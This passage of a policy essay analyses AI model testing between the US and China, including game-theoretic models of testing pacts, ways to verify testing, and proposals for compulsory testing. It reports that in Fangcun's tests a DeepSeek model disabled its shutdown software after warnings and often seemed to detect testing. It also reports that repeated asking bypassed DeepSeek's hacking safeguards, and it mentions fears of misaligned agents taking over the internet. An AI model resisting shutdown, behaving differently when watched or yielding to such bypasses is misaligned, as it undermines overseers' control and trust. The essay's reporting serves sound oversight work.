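CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model so far but placed it about eight months behind the leading American ones, and said the gap was widening. DeepSeek had described the model as roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI thought it was closer to the older GPT-5, except in maths, where it nearly matched the best American models. V4 Pro was also cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, in five of seven tests.

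The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant gap. Both measurements may be accurate, because the overall gap depends on which tests are included. V4 Pro would do much better in a ranking that gave more weight to maths.

CAISI's use of private tests is harder to judge. V4 Pro did worse on them than DeepSeek's claims suggested, perhaps because its training data included public test questions, but DeepSeek cannot check the private tests. The 2024 pilot showed that more careful prompting alone can raise a score by nine points. An American team that knew American models better could therefore unintentionally underrate a Chinese one, and outsiders could not tell this apart from a real weakness.

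Reports like this can damage trust even if every figure is correct. CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip exports to China, and a finding that China is falling behind can help American officials argue that the restrictions work. Chinese officials so have reason to see the report as part of the competition between the two countries. If Washington then proposes to exchange testing practices, as Bessent has, they may wonder whether the information they share will appear in the next ranking.

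An American institute can download an open Chinese model and test it with its safeguards removed, but a Chinese institute cannot do the same with the most capable American models, which are closed. The US government therefore has less need to ask China for access.

Tests of safeguards can be more useful to the side being tested than rankings of ability. Britain's institute found that users could get around DeepSeek's safeguards on hacking just by asking again, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a July 2026 newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI. DeepSeek could act on that finding even if it distrusted the British government's motives.

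Findings from within China may be harder for Beijing to dismiss. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, published 34 tests of a newer DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that Fangcun used the public version and took no money from DeepSeek. Fangcun found the model safer than earlier versions in several respects, but warned that it often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

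American reports on Chinese safety practices can also be one-sided in their comparisons. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 (3.6%), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm gave no comparable figure for American companies. It also counted every release equally. Concordia counted companies instead, and found that half of the ten leading Chinese developers had published some results in the past year. Both counts point to a lack of published evidence in China, but the SemiAnalysis figure doesn't show how much worse China is than the United States.

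### Contacts with Chinese testers

The China AI Safety and Development Association has been China's counterpart to the foreign institutes since February 2025. It is a coalition of existing Chinese organisations that represents the country in talks abroad and advises the government. In June 2025 it did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Western institutes could therefore hold talks with the association, but they had no obvious Chinese laboratory with which to repeat experiments.

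No Chinese institute took part in the network's three exercises, even though the tests covered Mandarin and Cantonese. There also appears to be no public record of a Chinese body and a Western government institute testing a model together.

The closest thing to joint red teaming took place in Singapore in late 2024, when the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, invited people from nine Asian countries, including China, to look for cultural bias in four language models. Participants wrote their own prompts in English and their own languages, which made the exercise closer to real red teaming than the network's fixed questions. But they did not represent their governments, and cultural bias is a much less sensitive subject than weapons or hacking.

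Chinese and Western experts also meet in the ISO working groups on AI testing and at workshops such as the one that Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held in December 2024. They can compare ideas about methods there, but finding out whether a team in Beijing and a team in Washington would get the same score from the same model would take a joint test like the one the American, British and Singaporean teams ran.

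### The depth of agreement so far

The network's members can now describe a test in many of the same terms, run it on common software and trace a disagreement to its cause, but they still have no common method for red teaming.

The member institutes have not tried to agree on a pass mark. They told readers not to judge a model's safety from the results of the second exercise, which avoided the question of what a government should do about a bad score. Most members relied on tests that another institute had run, a modest form of mutual acceptance, but none has promised to rely on such tests when deciding whether to allow a model.

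China and the Western governments agree on little beyond vocabulary, and barely on that, mostly in unfinished ISO drafts. Repeating the 2024 pilot with a Chinese team would be an easy next step. The teams could use an open model and harmless questions, so neither government would have to reveal a secret or accept the other's conclusions.

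## Why a testing standard is harder to agree than a hotline

Governments can easily agree to a joint exercise with harmless questions because the results have no consequences. Under a binding standard, a company might have to hold back a finished model for weeks during testing, and its government would want to know that foreign rivals were waiting too. This is less of a worry with a hotline, because a country usually gains little by leaving a message unanswered.

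The political scientist Arthur Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguished two kinds of problem that lead self-interested states to make decisions jointly. In coordination problems, states want to avoid the same bad outcome and mainly need to know what the others will do, like drivers choosing a side of the road. In collaboration problems, all of them would be better off if everyone kept a promise, but each would do better still by breaking it while the others kept it, so states need a way to detect cheating.

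### Payoffs from answering and from testing

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each decide whether to answer a hotline and whether to test their new models. The table gives illustrative payoffs for country A, where higher is better. Country B faces the same payoffs.

| What the countries do | Hotline | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer, or both test | 3 | 3 |
| Only A answers, or only A tests | 0 | 0 |
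| Only B answers, or only B tests | 1 | 4 |
| Neither answers, or neither tests | 1 | 1 |

On the hotline, A gets 3 if both sides answer and 1 if it ignores the line, whatever B does. If A answers and B doesn't, A gets 0, because it has admitted an accident to someone who won't respond. Each side therefore does better to answer if it expects the other to answer, and to ignore the line if it expects the other to ignore it, so both mutual answering and mutual ignoring can last. A should answer if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will, because 3 × 1/3 equals the 1 it gets by ignoring the line. Test messages and joint drills can raise that estimate without any threat of punishment.

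Testing differs from a hotline in only one payoff. A country that skips tests while its rival runs them gets 4, because its companies gain a head start. Skipping is also better if the rival skips, because the country then gets 1 instead of 0. A single round is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries skip and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both tested.

### How slow detection defeats a testing pact

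Governments face this choice again with each generation of models, so a government that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose both countries test until one discovers that the other has skipped testing, after which neither tests again. How well the threat of ending cooperation deters cheating depends on the weight, w, that a government gives the next round compared with the present one. This weight ranges from 0, if the government doesn't care about the next round, to 1, if it cares equally about both.

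A country that always tests gets 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, or 3/(1 − w) in total. A country that cheats gets 4 once and, if its rival detects the cheating before the next round, 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + w/(1 − w). Always testing is at least as good as cheating if w is 1/3 or more.

If detection takes three rounds, the cheat gets 4 three times before its payoff falls to 1. Honesty then does at least as well as cheating only if w³ is at least 1/3, so w must be at least 0.69. If detection takes six rounds, w must be at least 0.83. When the weight w is 0.5, honesty is worth 6 in total, while cheating is worth 5 if it is detected immediately and 7.25 if detection takes three rounds.

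A patient government might easily give the next round a weight of 0.69, but the weight also reflects the chance that later rounds will matter. A government that sees a 40% chance that the current generation of models will settle the race with its rival cannot give the next round a weight above 0.6. With the same payoffs, a pact between two such governments could survive if cheating came to light within two rounds, which requires a weight of 0.58, but not if detection took three rounds, which requires 0.69.

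Governments can quickly discover a broken hotline by sending regular test messages, but they have no comparable way to discover that a foreign developer has skipped its red-teaming. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record what its own agent had done in the Australian Medicare portal, and a foreign government would have had much less information. Even a disaster would not prove that a developer had skipped its red-teaming, because developers who test honestly can still miss problems.

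If a generation of models lasts four months, three rounds take a year. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. If he was right, people might discover the cheating from the damage before any inspector found it.

### Ways to check that a company has tested

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access similar to its staff's. Amodei considers them the key step in making promises verifiable and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks. Embedded evaluators can see problems that testers who receive only the finished model would miss. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which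 arose much earlier in development.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish.

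OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

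Evaluators still depend on companies' goodwill. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six, over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Both stood by their findings but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

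A foreign government would have even more reason for doubt. METR could tell the Chinese government that Anthropic had carried out its tests, but the government would have to trust an American non-profit chosen by an American company. It would trust Chinese evaluators more, but Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR and would be very unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into its offices.

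To produce a signed test record, testers compute digital fingerprints of the model file and the full results, then sign both with a secret key, as software companies do with updates. Another government can then confirm, without a visit, who issued the record, which model it covers and that nobody has changed it since. But a signature does not show how hard the testers tried. A developer could also test one model and release another, unless someone compared the fingerprint with that of the model in use. The cryptography is decades old, but governments would still have to agree on what a record must contain and whose signatures to accept.

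Inspectors could visit data centres, read logs and question staff. Nuclear inspectors can tell civilian fuel production from weapons work by how highly the uranium is enriched, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no comparable physical traces of forbidden computing. They would learn more by choosing some tests and watching staff repeat them on the model. This could expose a company that had made up its original results, but it would also show the inspectors how capable the model was.

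Hardware could do some of this verification without visitors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party. They might report, with only a yes or no, whether the chips had run an agreed test on a model before serving it to customers. Both countries would have to believe that nobody could tamper with the mechanism. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites an estimate that such technology could take several years to develop and deploy. In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still urged the United States to speed up work on verification between parties that distrust each other.

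| Method | What it can show | Secrets it exposes | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Whether staff follow the procedures the company describes | Internal systems, training methods and unreleased models | Early arrangements at two American companies |
| Signed test records | Who tested which model, and whether the results have changed | Very few until someone asks for the results | Established cryptography, but no agreed international record |
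| Inspections | Whether records exist and staff can repeat selected results | Data-centre security and the model's abilities | Established for nuclear sites; no public example between AI rivals |
| Hardware-based checks | Whether chips ran an agreed test | Few, if the mechanism is secure | Research and proposals |

A check can deter cheating even if it sometimes misses it. If a check has a chance q of exposing cheating in each round, honesty is the better strategy when the weight a party gives the next round is at least 1/(1 + 2q). A check with a 20% chance requires a weight of at least 0.71. Three such checks, if independent, would together have a 49% chance and require only 0.51. This supports combining methods, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) does with its six layers.

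*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verifying many kinds of AI agreement is probably feasible, even at short notice, but would need strong political will and some participation from the countries being checked. Neither the United States nor China has offered the other that kind of access.

Verification can also produce false accusations, because two honest teams can reach different verdicts on the same model. A check might, for example, wrongly accuse an honest country an average of once every 20 rounds. A pact that ended after one suspicious result would therefore probably end by mistake. The first response to such a result should be a repeat test, and any penalty should be temporary.

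### Test results as secrets

A test report can reveal what a model is able to do before anyone outside the company has used it, while an incident alert reveals one accident, which the victim may already have noticed. If American testers found that a new model could take over the controls of a water plant, Beijing would learn from their report about both a danger and a possible American weapon. Better testing would make the report more useful to Chinese intelligence.

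Governments have security reasons to keep test results to themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that the transparency needed for mutual checks could speed up technology transfer between competing states and make their race worse. A state that is behind would learn more from an exchange of full reports than the leader would.

Companies also have commercial reasons to limit what they share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A person who knew about past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risks. The Indian Express reported that the companies discussed having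 employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at a competitor at the same time.

Leaving out details makes a report safer to share but less convincing. A report containing only the word "passed" reveals little about a model, but gives a foreign expert almost nothing to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. Governments could exchange these claims and the verdicts on them, or share full results only for older models to reveal less about their latest capabilities.

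American secrecy may already be less effective than it seems. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing the weights of American models. If so, Chinese experts could run their own tests on them. That would be a reason to improve security, but would hardly persuade American officials to share more information.

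### What the simple payoffs leave out

The payoffs make a hotline look easier to agree than it is. A government can falsely call an attack an accident, so a country that answers and believes the message may end up worse off than one that ignores it. Refusing a call can also bring political benefits. Beijing may have thought it would strengthen its bargaining position after the United States shot down the balloon. If such benefits raised a country's payoff from 1 to 4 when it ignores a partner who answers, the hotline game would become identical to the testing game.

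The testing game may understate the incentive to test, because testing also protects the country that does it. If skipping tests causes a country more than 1 point of harm at home, skipping is worth less than 3 points when the rival tests and less than 0 when the rival also skips. Testing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane calls it "harmony" when states help each other by pursuing their own interests, and distinguishes this from cooperation, which requires them to adjust their policies.

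A model that helps amateurs create a virus threatens the country that built it as well as others, while a model that excels at breaking into foreign networks may look like an advantage to that country's government. Governments should therefore find it easier to keep a promise to test for biological dangers than a promise to test for hacking ability. But a country that needs the tests for its own safety is unlikely to stop testing to punish another country for cheating, so it would need a different penalty, such as trade restrictions.

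The table also treats each country as a single player, although companies bear most of the delay. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

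A six-week testing delay could erase half of one company's three-month lead over an American competitor, but less than a fifth of the eight-month lead that CAISI estimated the United States has over China. If every American developer had to wait equally long, none would fall behind another. The national loss would grow if the delay recurred with each generation and China did not wait, since about six such delays would use up the lead. But for any single model, competition between American companies may be a bigger obstacle to careful testing than competition with China, and a national law could remove much of that domestic obstacle.

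### Proposals to make testing compulsory

As of May 2026, CAISI tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). In June, Amodei proposed stricter rules in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Qualified outsiders would test frontier models before release, much as aviation authorities require aircraft inspections, and a government agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks, The Decoder reported.

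A framework Anthropic published at the same time would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if their developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. According to Quartz, the framework deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and the use of AI to speed up AI development.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for American legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

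- Developers would assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or accredited outsiders would test and audit models, and officials could block their release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
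- Officials could stop the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security did not match its abilities.

Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Narrower proposals are already before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is ten times Anthropic's (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so it would leave out some models that Anthropic's framework covers.

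The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during red teaming or other structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). So it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

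Any strong US law would be hard to pass. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Even if they all supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and 11 to help override a veto by Trump. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

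Compulsory tests might also change little. The major American developers already test their models before release, and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that a legal duty would constrain them. He argues that Anthropic has shown a company can write one safety document to comply with the law and another to guide its real decisions. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), two researchers at the AI Futures Project fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be.

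In the same article, Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI doubts Anthropic's sincerity. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Congress could test Amodei's commitment by drafting the law he describes and asking Anthropic to support it.

### Could national laws replace a treaty?

If the United States and China each required testing for their own protection, they could get much of the benefit of a treaty without negotiating one. Each law would apply to the companies whose work is delayed by testing. A domestic regulator could demand documents, question employees and impose fines, so it should detect a skipped test sooner than a foreign government would. Neither country would have to show its results to the other.

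National laws can also apply to some foreign developers. A government could bar a foreign chatbot from its market until government testers had approved the model. It could not use this power over a model that a foreign company used only internally, and it would struggle to control one whose weights anyone could download.

A rival government could read the law but could not easily see whether officials enforced it. Washington might exempt models built for its armed forces, or approve a model with poor results because it feared that a Chinese competitor was catching up. Beijing could do the same. Each government would then again be tempted to skip tests, and companies would press for exceptions whenever a foreign rival seemed to be gaining.

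American supporters of compulsory testing also support policies that Beijing opposes. Amodei applauded the plan for an incident channel with China, but he backs three export-control bills, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Wiblin thinks stronger export controls would help Washington negotiate an AI treaty if it ever wanted one. Those controls could also make China more suspicious of American safety proposals.

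Domestic laws could still make a later agreement easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that many verification methods work for both national and international rules. If regulators required signed test records from their own companies, they would have records to exchange with a rival country. Legislators could also make longer tests compulsory only once another country adopted a similar rule, so that neither country had to accept a long delay alone.

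National laws could achieve much of what a treaty would for dangers that each government fears at home, such as an engineered virus or a model that escapes control. They would reassure other countries less about a model's hacking ability, because the government enforcing the law might want to use that ability against those countries.
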